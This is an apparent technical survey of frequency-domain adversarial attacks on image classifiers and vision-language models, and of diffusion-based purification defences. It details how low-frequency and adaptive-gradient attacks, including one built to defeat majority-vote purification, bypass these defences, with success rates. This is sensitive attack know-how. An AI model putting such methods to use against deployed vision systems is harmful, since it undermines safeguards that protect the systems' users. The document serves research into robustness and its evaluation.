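*Same Answer, Different Representations* reports a much smaller difference for complete vision-language models. PGD succeeded in 79.0% of cases when limited to low frequencies and in 82.25% when limited to high frequencies. These figures concern the models' answers, not just their embeddings, and the cut-off between low and high may differ. But the low-frequency success rate is hard to reconcile with the claim that attacks on these models have to be high-frequency.

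### Attacks confined to low frequencies

The most direct test of whether adversarial perturbations need fine detail comes from Guo and colleagues' paper on low-frequency attacks. They first added random noise from different frequency ranges, all with the same ℓ2 length, to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Noise limited to about the lowest eighth of frequencies in each direction caused the most errors, and noise spread over all frequencies caused the fewest.

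They then optimised perturbations with full knowledge of the model, using a method by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest successful change. The search space shrinks quickly as the limit on frequency tightens. One eighth of the frequencies in each direction leaves 28 × 28 components in each of three colour channels, or 2,352 in place of 150,528. These were the results, with the typical change calculated from the mean squared errors in the paper:

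| Frequencies allowed in each direction | Components | Success rate | Typical change, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 |
| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 |
| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 |

At one eighth, the attack still succeeded every time, with perturbations about 1.6 times as long as those of the unrestricted attack. The finest stripes it could use had a period of about 17 pixels. By the formula in the previous section, a Gaussian blur with σ = 1 would leave at least 87% of the amplitude of every wave in such a perturbation. Guo and his co-authors describe the changes as imperceptible.

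Restricting the noise to low frequencies also reduced the number of queries that black-box attacks needed. In the *boundary attack*, the attacker sees only the model's label. They start from an image that the model gets wrong and move it towards the original photograph. At each step they add random noise and keep the result only if the model still gets it wrong. The attack needed a median of 4,020 queries to reduce the typical change to 8 grey levels with noise over all frequencies, but 1,128 with low-frequency noise, because more of the random steps succeeded.

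A second attack used the model's scores on many noisy copies of the image to estimate a gradient towards a chosen wrong label. Limiting the noise to the lower half of the frequencies in each direction reduced the median number of queries from 22,389 to 12,444.

Guo and colleagues also preprocessed the model's input with either JPEG compression or a reduction to 3 bits of colour. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either treatment, but the low-frequency version got past both within 30,000 queries. The attacker did not need to know which treatment was in use.

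Colour reduction rounds each pixel separately and does not average neighbours, so frequency filtering does not easily explain both results. The low-frequency attack may have succeeded against colour reduction because its random steps were more effective to begin with.

Two more recent attacks produce smoother perturbations. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), the attacker changes an image generator's compressed representation of the image, then decodes it into pixels. The decoder turns these changes into smooth patterns, with most of their energy near zero frequency. *TESSER* (2025) adds a smoothness term to an attack on vision transformers. This reduces the high-frequency share of its perturbations to about 45–47%, by a measure based on the logarithm of each frequency's strength, and helps them transfer to other models.

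An attack's spectrum therefore depends on how the attacker builds it as well as on the model, as Yin and colleagues had noted about their own measurements. The attacks by Guo and colleagues show that perturbations need not be high-frequency.

### Defences tested with frequency as the only difference

The remaining claim is that these defences work because the attacks they face are high-frequency. Removing fine detail from attacked images and counting the recovered labels doesn't settle this. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* points out that the reverse test doesn't work properly, because removing the coarse part of an attacked image also removes most of what identifies the object. A better test limits the frequencies of the perturbation without filtering the photograph.

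Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, ran that test on 1,000 images against the four best defences from a competition at the NeurIPS 2017 conference. All four placed an image treatment in front of a group of classifiers that included the same adversarially trained network. For the test, Sharma and his co-authors put each treatment in front of that network alone:

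- a learned denoiser, which aims to make the classifier respond to the denoised image as it would to the clean one, and which won the competition;
- random resizing and padding;
- a combination of shearing, shifting, zooming and rotation;
- median smoothing.

The attack, which had won the attack side of the competition, was a version of PGD with momentum, in which each step carries over some of the direction of earlier steps. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 to cause any error, in one step or ten, and by up to 32/255 over ten steps to produce a chosen label.

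To restrict the perturbation's frequencies, the attacker applied the cosine transform to it, zeroed all components except the permitted ones and transformed the result back into pixels. The attacker did this throughout the optimisation, and so searched only among perturbations that met the restriction. The main low-frequency mask kept the lowest 128 × 128 of 299 × 299 components in each colour channel, or about 18%.

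Any mask narrows the attacker's search, which might itself change the success rate. Sharma and his co-authors therefore also tried masks that kept the same number of high, middle or randomly chosen components. The low-frequency mask did best in every setting, so the narrower search alone could not explain its success. The comparison with an unrestricted attack was more varied:

| Target | Success of the low-frequency attack compared with the unrestricted one |
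|---|---|
| Ordinary network, known to the attacker | Lower |
| Adversarially trained network, known to the attacker | Higher in one step or for a chosen label, similar for any error in ten steps |
| The same network behind one of the four treatments, which the attacker ignores | Much higher in all cases |
| Defended networks, through transfer from other models | Higher for any error, while neither attack could produce a chosen label |
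| Ordinary network, through transfer from other ordinary models | No higher |

The treatments added almost no protection against low-frequency perturbations. With the winning denoiser in place, the attack succeeded as often as it did against the adversarially trained network alone. The adversarially trained network was about as vulnerable to these perturbations as the ordinary one.

This is strong evidence that these four treatments worked because the attacks were high-frequency. The protection almost disappeared when the perturbation became coarser, although the network, treatments and size limits stayed the same and the attacker did not optimise through the treatment.

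Only median smoothing resembles a blur, but a smooth pattern can also withstand the others. If resizing or shifting moves stripes with a period of 4 pixels by one pixel, they are a quarter of a cycle out of place and have no correlation with the original stripes. Stripes with a period of 32 pixels keep a correlation of 0.98 after the same movement. Coarse perturbations therefore tolerate small movements for much the same reason that they tolerate averaging.

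The effect did not hold on CIFAR-10, where Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network that mislabelled 12.9% of clean images. With full knowledge of the network and a perturbation limit of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 54.6% of images when it could use all frequencies. Restricting it to the lowest 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 frequency components reduced this to 46.4%, and restricting it to the lowest 4 × 4 reduced it to 26.5%. They attribute the difference from ImageNet to the small size of the images, which leaves little room for a varied spectrum. The experiment with shrunken ImageNet pictures suggests that the content of the dataset matters too.

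### Less sensitivity to noise, more to fog

Frequency also helps explain why defences built into training can make a model worse at some tasks. Yin and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on images with common kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and simulated fog. They compared an ordinary model with one trained on images with added Gaussian noise, one trained on attacked images, and one trained with a low-pass filter in front. These are the accuracies, in per cent, averaged over five levels of damage:

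| Test images | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Adversarially trained | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Shot noise (grain) | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 89.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 |

All three modified models did better on grain and blur, which mainly affect high frequencies, and worse on fog and reduced contrast, which mainly affect low frequencies. In the Fourier heat maps, noise training and adversarial training likewise made the models much less sensitive to high-frequency waves but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest-frequency ones. On ImageNet, noise training raised accuracy on noisy images from 44.9% to 69.6% and lowered it on foggy ones from 57.2% to 47.4%.

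A likely reason is that the modified models learned to ignore fine detail and so relied more on coarse content. Fog is not designed to fool a classifier, so these figures do not measure resistance to attack, but they do fit the findings of Sharma and his co-authors. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also cites other work in which adversarial training made models more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations.

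However, two changes with the same average spectrum can have very different effects. Yin and colleagues trained a model on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog. The model became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The effects presumably differ because fog has a spatial arrangement that random noise lacks.

Adversarial training can reduce the weakness at low frequencies. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* used low-frequency perturbations in adversarial training, and the resulting models resisted attacks in the same band well. Defenders who want protection at those frequencies evidently have to include them in training.

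### Visibility and the meaning of "low"

Filtering could still be useful if it forced attackers to make changes that people notice. Sharma and colleagues made low-frequency perturbations that were visible at a limit of 16/255, although the objects remained recognisable. They suggest that a model that relied on low frequencies might resist imperceptible attacks without the extra computation that adversarial training requires.

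But low-frequency perturbations are not always visible. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* reports that people could not see them in larger images such as ImageNet's, for which its experiments used a limit of 4/255. The perturbations of about 2 grey levels in the white-box attack by Guo et al. were also hard to see. Perturbation size probably explains most of the disagreement, since a limit of 16/255 allows a change of 16 grey levels over a wide area.

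In *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, Deng and Karam (2020) made universal perturbations, which are single patterns that an attacker can add to any image. They limited the change at each frequency according to how easily people notice it, which generally allowed larger changes at the highest frequencies. Even so, perturbing only the middle frequencies changed far more labels than perturbing only the low or only the high ones. Perturbing the middle and high frequencies together changed the label of 91.7% of images.

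Researchers' concern about visibility also affects which attacks they publish. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) limits its attacks to middle and high frequencies because low-frequency changes were noticeable. When researchers select attacks this way, high-frequency examples will dominate the literature even if models have weaknesses at every frequency.

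Studies are also hard to compare because "low" has no standard meaning. The table gives each study's limit as the period of the finest horizontal or vertical stripes that count as low-frequency. The last column shows how much of those stripes' amplitude a blur with σ = 1 would keep.

| Study | Limit of "low" | Finest period, in pixels | Amplitude kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Lowest 28 of 224 in each direction | 16.6 | 0.93 |
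| Nie and colleagues | 30 cycles across 224 pixels, if those are the units | 7.5 | 0.70 |
| Deng and Karam | Lowest diagonals of an 8 × 8 block | 5.3 | 0.50 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Lowest 128 of 299 in each direction | 4.7 | 0.41 |
| *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* | First half of the 64 waves in an 8 × 8 block | 2.3 | 0.02 |

A light blur would therefore remove almost all the strength of some perturbations classed as low-frequency in one study, but leave others nearly unchanged. Anyone claiming that low-frequency attacks survive blurring needs to state the frequency cut-off and the blur strength.

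Adversarial perturbations only tend to be high-frequency, most strongly for ordinary convolutional networks on small images, and attackers who use low frequencies instead need larger perturbations. How much larger is uncertain. On an ImageNet network, the low-frequency perturbations of Guo et al. had to be 1.6 times as long in ℓ2 norm, whereas Nie et al. needed an ℓ∞ limit eight times as large on CLIP. These figures come from different models, norms and cut-offs, so they do not give a general ratio. The extra size matters most when a person will look at the image. Where software processes pictures that nobody checks, an attacker can often use the larger change.

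## How diffusion purification works and what it keeps

A blur weakens the same frequencies in every image. Diffusion purification instead uses a network that has learned what ordinary images look like, so it might remove an attacker's texture and still leave the texture of grass or wool. The defence first adds far more noise than an attack would, to try to mask the perturbation, and the network then rebuilds the picture.

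### Adding noise and removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the standard version, DiffPure. It uses a diffusion model trained on ordinary images, so the defender needs no examples of attacks and can leave the classifier as it is. The first step mixes the image with noise:

*x*(*t*) = √α · *x* + √(1 − α) · ε

Here *x* is the image as received, with pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The noise ε is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, drawn separately for each pixel value. The noise time *t* runs from 0 to 1 and sets α. At *t* = 0, α is 1 and the image is unchanged. As *t* approaches 1, α falls almost to 0 and almost only noise remains.

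The second step runs the diffusion model backwards from *x*(*t*) to time 0. At each of many small steps, the network estimates the *score*, which is the direction in which the noisy image would become more probable. The program moves the image slightly in that direction, adds a little fresh noise and repeats. The classifier then receives the result.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, describe a common schedule of 1,000 steps, in which the variance of the noise added at each step rises steadily from 0.0001 to 0.02. After 150 steps, at *t* = 0.15, α is about 0.79, so the noisy image is 0.89*x* + 0.46ε. Dividing by 0.89 gives the noise relative to the image:

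*y* = *x* + σε, with σ = √((1 − α)/α) ≈ 0.52

From here on, σ means this relative noise, not the width of a blur. On a scale of 255 grey levels, 0.52 is about 66.

The defender has to choose the noise time, because too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much destroys the object in the picture. Nie, Guo and their co-authors used 0.1 for CIFAR-10 with attacks of 8/255, and 0.15 for ImageNet with attacks of 4/255. For portraits, where the classifier only had to decide whether a person wore glasses, they used values up to 0.5.

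### The pull towards natural images

The reverse process does not search for the original image. Ideally, it draws an image *x̂* at random, with a probability proportional to

*p*(*x̂*) · exp(−‖*x̂* − *y*‖² / 2σ²)

The first factor is the probability of *x̂* among natural images. The second falls as *x̂* moves away from the noisy image *y*. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) gives a version that measures the distance from the input. The formula here measures it from *y*, because the reverse process receives only *y*.

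With little noise, closeness dominates and the output resembles the attacked image, but as the noise increases, naturalness starts to dominate and the output may be a convincing picture of something else. Purification is usually justified on the grounds that attacked images are unnatural, so the process should rarely produce one. This argument doesn't apply to perturbations that turn an image into another that is about as natural, for instance by slightly brightening the whole sky. Naturalness then doesn't favour the original, and closeness favours the attacked version.

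The first of DiffPure's two theorems is that the KL divergence between noisy clean images and noisy attacked images can only shrink as the noise time increases. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The theorem does not give the size of the divergence at the noise time used.

The second theorem bounds the ℓ2 distance between the purified image and the clean original by the sum of the full length of the perturbation, a term for the noise and a term for the score network. The last two terms grow with the noise time, so the bound is smallest when the defender does not purify. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels at *t* = 0.15, the noise term alone exceeds 300, while a perturbation of 8/255 has a length of at most 28. The theorem explains why too much noise is harmful, but it cannot show that purification removes an attack.

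### The fraction kept at each frequency

A simplified model gives a clearer answer. Suppose that the strength of each wave in natural images follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance *S*, independently of the other waves. *S* is then the natural-image power at that frequency, while the noise contributes the same power, σ², at every frequency. If a wave has strength *z* in the noisy image, the probability of a purified strength *a* is proportional to

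exp(−*a*² / 2*S*) · exp(−(*a* − *z*)² / 2σ²)

This is largest where *a*/*S* = (*z* − *a*)/σ², which gives

*a* = *S*/(*S* + σ²) · *z*

A Gaussian distribution peaks at its average, so on average purification keeps the fraction *S*/(*S* + σ²) of what it receives at that frequency. The strength *z* is the sum of the original wave, the attacker's change and the noise, so purification keeps the same fraction of each. This fraction is close to 1 where natural images have much more power than the noise, and close to 0 where they have much less.

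To put numbers on this, take an idealised image of 256 by 256 pixels whose power falls as 1/*f*², with pixel values that vary by a standard deviation of 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1. At *t* = 0.15 the model gives these fractions, shown beside those for the Gaussian blur of one pixel's width:

| Pattern | Kept by purification, in the model | Kept by the blur |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel checkerboard | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
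| Stripes of period 4 pixels | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Stripes of period 8 pixels | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Stripes of period 16 pixels | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Stripes of period 32 pixels | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Stripes of period 64 pixels | 0.99 | 0.995 |

So in its average effect on a perturbation, purification at this noise level is much like a light blur. More noise moves the cut-off towards coarser patterns, at a price. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, report ImageNet accuracy for DiffPure at three noise times, with PGD limited to 4/255. The second and third columns are calculated from the schedule and the model above:

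| Noise time | Relative noise σ | Period at which half is kept | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 8 pixels | 74.0% | 40.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 14 pixels | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| 0.4 | 2.03 | 24 pixels | 61.7% | 41.7% |

At 0.4, the noise already lowers both accuracies, but the model predicts that patterns with a period of more than 24 pixels would keep over half their strength. A defender can't remove coarse perturbations just by adding more noise, because the classifier needs content at the same frequencies.

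### One budget, spent on fine or coarse changes

Suppose an attacker may change each value of a 256 by 256 colour image by up to 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 16/255, or 0.063, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the attacker changes all 196,608 values by the full amount, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.063 × √196,608, or about 27.8. The cosine transform doesn't change that length, and the noise still has a standard deviation of 0.52 in each component.

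If the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly over all components, each gets 0.063, or 0.12 times the noise. If the attacker concentrates the same length in the 768 lowest-frequency components (16 by 16 in each colour channel), each gets 27.8/√768, which is about 1.0, or 1.9 times the noise. The finest horizontal or vertical stripes among these components have a period of about 34 pixels.

The figure of 1.9 is an upper limit, because a smooth pattern that peaks at 8/255 is weaker than that in most places. A single wave of stripes, for example, has 71% of the length of a pattern that is at 8/255 everywhere. But the attacker could concentrate that wave in one component per channel, where it would be about 22 times as strong as the noise.

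According to the model, the evenly spread perturbation keeps about 8% of its energy, so its length falls from 27.8 to about 8, while the packed one keeps at least 88%.

The reverse process removes the fine perturbation by shrinking every wave at frequencies where natural images have little power. Noise alone does not hide the perturbation, because a classifier can add up tiny effects over a great many components, as in the weighted sum that Goodfellow and his co-authors used to explain adversarial examples. A weighted sum aligned with the perturbation would shift by 27.8/0.52, or about 54 standard deviations of the noise, whichever frequencies the attacker had chosen.

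The reverse process also adds randomness, about as much at low frequencies as the first step did, so two purifications of the same image differ noticeably. In the model, however, the attacker's average shift is the same in both.

### Where a real purifier departs from the model

The fraction *S*/(*S* + σ²) treats an image as a collection of independent Gaussian waves, but the waves in a photograph depend on one another. A sharp edge, for example, consists of many waves whose peaks line up, and a diffusion network can recognise the edge and restore it, including its fine components. The network might also remove a coarse pattern that no photograph would contain, such as regular ripples across a face. The fraction therefore describes a tendency, and more or less of a particular perturbation may survive than it predicts.

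Colour changes appear to follow the tendency of coarse changes to survive purification. Nie, Guo and their co-authors acknowledge that DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions, which they attribute to diffusion models' sensitivity to colour. A colour cast is also about as coarse as a change can be, so we would expect it to survive for that reason too.

Attacks built for one defence and tried on another show that DiffPure clearly differs from a blur. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues optimised perturbations through a Gaussian blur roughly as strong as the one the model predicts for DiffPure. With a limit of 4/255, these attacks succeeded on every image against the blur but on only 7.8% against DiffPure. Attacks optimised through a fast diffusion purifier succeeded on 96.2% of images against the blur and 63.6%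 against DiffPure. If DiffPure were just a blur, the first set of attacks should have succeeded against it far more often. Its heavy random noise and what it has learned about images could both account for the difference.

Wang and his co-authors also examined whether purifiers undo small changes. They added random noise of plus or minus 16/255 to an image, five times over, and averaged ten purifications of each noisy version. They then compared each average with that of the unaltered image and sorted every location into one of three groups:

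- *purified*, where the output stayed within 2/255 of its value for the unaltered image;
- *smooth*, where the output always moved in the same direction, whichever sign the added noise had;
- *sensitive*, where the response still depended on the noise or was unstable.

Wang and colleagues found that few locations were purified and many were smooth, and they conclude that purification rarely restores the original image. Instead, it tends to weaken a perturbation by pushing the output in a consistent direction that has little to do with the perturbation. Diffusion purifiers also made stronger structured changes to clean images than blurring or JPEG compression did.

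The second finding fits the formula for the reverse process, which produces a plausible image but cannot identify the one the attacker started from. The first finding needs some caution because the experiment used random noise, and a perturbation optimised through the purifier may behave differently. Every comparison also starts from the same average of ten random purifications. Chance error in that average could shift all five responses in the same direction and, by itself, make as many as three locations in ten look smooth.

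### Purifiers that protect low frequencies

Several later methods try to lose less of the image. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022), known as GDMP, uses the attacked image as a reference during the reverse process. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes this as a response to a trade-off in noise time, where a long time removes the perturbation but a short one keeps the output similar to the input. In the formula above, guidance gives closeness more weight, so it should preserve more of both the picture and the attack.

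FreqPure, the method of Pei and colleagues, protects the low frequencies explicitly. They compared attacked images with the originals and found that the damage to both the amplitude of the waves and their phase, the position of their peaks, tended to increase with frequency. At each reverse step, FreqPure does the following:

1. It takes the network's current estimate of the clean image and splits it into amplitudes and phases.
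2. It replaces the low-frequency amplitudes with those of the image as received.
3. It limits the low-frequency phases to a narrow range around those of the image as received.
4. It keeps the network's estimate at all other frequencies, recombines everything and continues with the next step.

Pei and colleagues let the phase vary somewhat because attacks affect it at every frequency, so copying it exactly would preserve the perturbation. They copy the low-frequency amplitudes exactly because the attacks they measured barely changed them. If an attack did change these amplitudes, the method would copy the change back into the picture at every step.

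On CIFAR-10, FreqPure reached 92.2% clean accuracy and 59.4% under PGD with a limit of 8/255. Under AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, accuracy was 77.4%. Switching off both frequency steps lowered it to 71.7%. On ImageNet, robust accuracy under PGD was 59.8%, well above the best DiffPure figure in the table. These attacks could use any frequency but were not steered towards low ones, and those on ImageNet ran for only 20 steps. Pei and colleagues warn that such defences are hard to evaluate because accurate gradients are difficult to compute.

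*MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines FreqPure with uneven noise. It divides the spectrum of the received image into bands, measures the average strength of each and gives weaker bands more weight. It then converts these weights into a map with one value per pixel and multiplies the Gaussian noise by the map. The paper describes this noise as aimed at the weak, mostly high-frequency bands, but independent noise has the same expected power at every frequency even when its strength varies from pixel to pixel. As written, the formula concentrates the noise in particular parts of the image, and the FreqPure steps protect the low frequencies.

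Huang and colleagues tested the method with a large version of CLIP as the classifier. These are accuracies in per cent:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, PGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 2.2 | 74.9 | 1.2 |
| DiffPure | 86.5 | 85.6 | 71.1 | 43.0 |
| FreqPure | 91.8 | 90.2 | – | – |
| MANI-Pure | 94.1 | 91.0 | 73.1 | 67.3 |

MANI-Pure lowers clean accuracy by less than one point on CIFAR-10 and less than two on ImageNet. Its robust accuracies are less convincing. On CIFAR-10, PGD lowered DiffPure's accuracy by only one point, which suggests that the attack barely worked against a purifier. The attack ran for 10 steps and averaged over 10 random draws. Two years earlier, Lee and Kim had used 200 steps and 20 draws and got very different results for DiffPure.

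### How measured robustness fell

In the original tests on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255, compared with 65.2% for the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. In another test, which covered different kinds of attack, DiffPure's accuracy was about 70% under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and 55% under an attack that slightly warps the image, whereas networks trained against one kind of attack did much worse on the others.

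In one of the paper's own experiments, accuracy under AutoAttack dropped to 39.9% when the reverse process added no fresh noise, although clean accuracy was slightly higher. Randomness therefore accounted for a large part of the measured robustness, but it is unclear whether it disrupted the perturbation or only the attacker's search.

*DiffAttack* (2023) lists randomness, unstable gradients and high memory use among the reasons earlier attacks on diffusion purification failed. Computing an exact gradient requires backpropagating through every reverse step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Nie, Guo and their co-authors avoided this with the *adjoint method*, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs a constant amount of memory.

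Lee and Kim found that this gradient was too inaccurate for a good attack because it depends on the quality of a numerical solver. They replaced the long reverse process with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and computed gradients directly through the shorter process. Under PGD with averaging over random draws, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 74.4% with the adjoint method to 46.8%. GDMP's fell from 75.6%, measured with the rough gradient substitute of Athalye and colleagues, to 24.1%. PGD was also stronger than AutoAttack, which left DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy.

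How tests counted successful attacks mattered as much as the gradients. Most tests purified the final attacked image once and recorded whether the classifier was right. This *single-draw* protocol misses much of the risk from a random defence, since an attacker may be able to submit the same image again. DiffHammer, a 2024 attack, came with a *worst-case* protocol that counts an attack as successful if any of ten purifications leads to a wrong label.

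Suppose each purification of an attacked image has an independent 10% chance of producing a wrong label. Robust accuracy on such images would be 90% in a single-draw test. The chance of at least one error in ten attempts is 65%, so robust accuracy under the worst-case protocol would be about 35%. The appropriate protocol depends on the use. Kassis and his co-authors point out that a login system might block someone after ten attempts, while a spammer can keep trying.

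Kassis and colleagues also found faults in the gradient code that earlier tests had used. Because of rounding, some programs called the network at slightly different noise times when computing the gradient than when purifying. Others averaged over too few random draws or ignored the paths through which guidance affects the output. DiffHammer's code contained a faulty version of Lee and Kim's shortcut. Kassis and colleagues' own software stores each intermediate image but not the calculations between them. It repeats those calculations one step at a time when it computes the gradient, which makes exact gradients practical.

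These are the main results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The classifiers come in two sizes and the attacks differ, so small gaps between rows mean little:

| Test | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| Early evaluations | 70.6% | 75.6% |
| Lee and Kim, single draw | 46.8% | 24.1% |
| DiffHammer, worst of ten | 22.7% | 27.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues, single draw | 48.1% | 19.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues, worst of ten | 17.2% | 7.0% |
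| Kassis and colleagues, majority of ten | 39.5% | 16.8% |

Correcting the gradients alone cut DiffPure's accuracy from 22.7% to 10.2% when Kassis and colleagues reran the DiffHammer attack under the same worst-case protocol. Their standard attack left it at 17.2%. They regard such gaps as random variation and argue that tailoring attacks to purification brings no benefit. The gap between the two attacks is 18 of the 256 test images, which seems rather large to dismiss, although DiffHammer did no better than the standard attack against GDMP.

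Results on ImageNet were similar. At 4/255, DiffPure kept 12.1% accuracy in the worst of eight purifications with a convolutional classifier and 21.1% with a vision transformer.

*DiffBreak* includes a theorem meant to explain these failures. Purification relies on the score network pointing towards natural images, but the network's output depends on the input, which the attacker controls. According to the theorem, an attacker who follows the exact gradient optimises the entire reverse process, steering it towards outputs that the classifier gets wrong. The network's weights stay the same, but its behaviour on this input changes, so the purifier is not a fixed barrier in front of the classifier. The theorem does not establish how far an attacker can steer the process within a given limit, so the evidence for that remains experimental.

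A later purifier, MimicDiffusion, starts from pure noise and uses the received image only as guidance. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.7%. Almost all of that was due to the attack lacking gradients, because standard software does not differentiate through guidance by default. With the gradients restored, Kassis and colleagues measured a worst-case robust accuracy of 2.7%, this time over 128 purifications.

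An attacker may not need access to the purifier in use. Wang and his co-authors optimised attacks through a fast diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tested them against eight other purifiers. At a limit of 4/255, the attacks succeeded on 58% to 96% of images. Ordinary PGD, which targeted only the classifier, succeeded on 6% of images protected by DiffPure. The attacker knew the classifier, which was the same throughout, but did not query the purifiers under attack.

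Kassis and colleagues propose replacing the single draw with a majority vote. The defender purifies the image several times, classifies each version and returns the most frequent label. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of error each time, the chance that more than half of ten purifications go wrong is about 1 in 7,000. Voting over ten purifications takes ten times as much computation as using one, and it comes without a proof, unlike the certificates that some researchers build from diffusion denoisers. The vote raised DiffPure's accuracy from 17.2% to 39.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 12.1% to 29.7% on ImageNet with the convolutional classifier.

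Voting evens out the differences between purifications, so it helps most when an attack succeeds on only a few of the random purifications. It can't remove a shift that appears in every purified copy. The frequency model predicts such a shift for coarse perturbations, and Kassis and colleagues designed a separate low-frequency attack to exploit this weakness.

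## Low-frequency attacks on diffusion purification

A majority vote over several purifications of an image restores some of the robustness lost to attacks that use accurate gradients. Kassis and colleagues designed their low-frequency attack to defeat that vote, and it does so almost completely. Unlike norm-bounded attacks, it spreads each change smoothly over neighbouring pixels and limits how different the picture looks instead of how much the pixel values change.

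### Smoothing filters that the attacker adjusts

The method comes from UnMarker, an earlier attack that removes image watermarks. Its main component is a smoothing filter with separate weights for every pixel. A Gaussian blur uses the same weights everywhere, so a blur strong enough to change the label would damage the whole picture. With separate weights, the attacker can smooth heavily where people are unlikely to notice and leave other areas alone. The filter also protects edges by giving less weight to neighbouring pixels whose colour in the original image differs strongly from the pixel's own.

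Filters can only mix existing pixel values, so the attacker also adds a change δ to the image before filtering, and the filters spread it out. If δ raises one pixel by 20 grey levels, a 5 by 5 filter with equal weights turns this into a rise of 0.8 levels in each of 25 pixels. The CIFAR-10 version applies four filters in a row, each between 3 and 7 pixels wide. Together they can spread a change to one pixel over 17 by 17 pixels of a 32 by 32 image.

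The size limit uses LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a measure of visual difference that passes both images through a trained network and compares the network's internal responses. Identical images have a distance of 0. Kassis and colleagues set the limit at 0.05, a threshold that earlier work had used for changes people do not notice. The attacker minimises

loss(*x′*) + *c* · max(LPIPS(*x*, *x′*) − 0.05, 0)

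Here *x* is the original image and *x′* is the attacked image. The loss measures how strongly the classifier still predicts the correct label after purification. The second term is zero within the limit. Beyond the limit it rises steeply, because *c* is 10,000 on ImageNet and 100 million on CIFAR-10.

The attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and the purifier. Starting with δ at zero and filters that leave the picture unchanged, the attacker repeats these steps:

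1. Add δ and apply the filters.
2. Purify many copies of the result, each with fresh noise, and classify them.
3. Stop if the majority vote is wrong and the LPIPS distance is at most 0.05.
4. Otherwise, compute gradients through the classifier, the purifier and the filters, average them over the copies, and adjust δ and the filter weights.

### Why a vote does not cancel smooth changes

Voting cancels only the part of an attack's effect that varies between purifications. Suppose the defender classifies 128 purified copies of an image and takes a majority vote between the correct label and one wrong label. If each copy has a 40% chance of getting the wrong label, the vote picks that label about 1% of the time, but if the chance is 60%, the vote picks it about 99% of the time. To beat the vote, the attacker has to make each copy more likely than not to get the wrong label.

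Kassis and colleagues argue that ordinary attacks fail against diffusion purification because they make large changes to individual pixels. The added noise dilutes these changes, so they have no effect in many of the random draws. In their conference slides, Kassis and colleagues add that high-frequency disruption severely limits how large an attack can be.

The simplified frequency model in the previous section supports the argument about noise. Let *k* be the fraction of a wave that purification keeps on average, and σ the relative noise. A change of strength *d* shifts the purified wave by *kd* on average. The purified wave also varies between draws, with a variance of *k*²σ² from the added noise and *k*σ² from the random reverse process. The ratio of the shift to the typical variation is therefore

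(*d*/σ) · √(*k*/(1 + *k*))

At DiffPure's ImageNet noise level, *k* is 0.97 for stripes with a period of 32 pixels and 0.05 for a one-pixel checkerboard. The square root √(*k*/(1 + *k*)) is 0.70 for the stripes and 0.22 for the checkerboard, so the coarse stripes stand out from the random variation about three times as clearly as a fine checkerboard of the same strength.

### Results against the majority vote

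Kassis and colleagues tested the attack on 256 random images from each dataset. On CIFAR-10, they used 128 purified copies for both the gradient and the vote. On ImageNet, where memory allowed fewer copies, they used 16 for the gradient and 8 for the vote.

| Purifier | Dataset | Classifiers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | ImageNet | 3 | 72.5–77.3% | 0% |
| GDMP | ImageNet | 3 | 71.9–75.0% | 0–0.39% |
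| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 92.2% | 2.73–3.13% |
| GDMP | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 92.2–93.4% | 0–0.39% |

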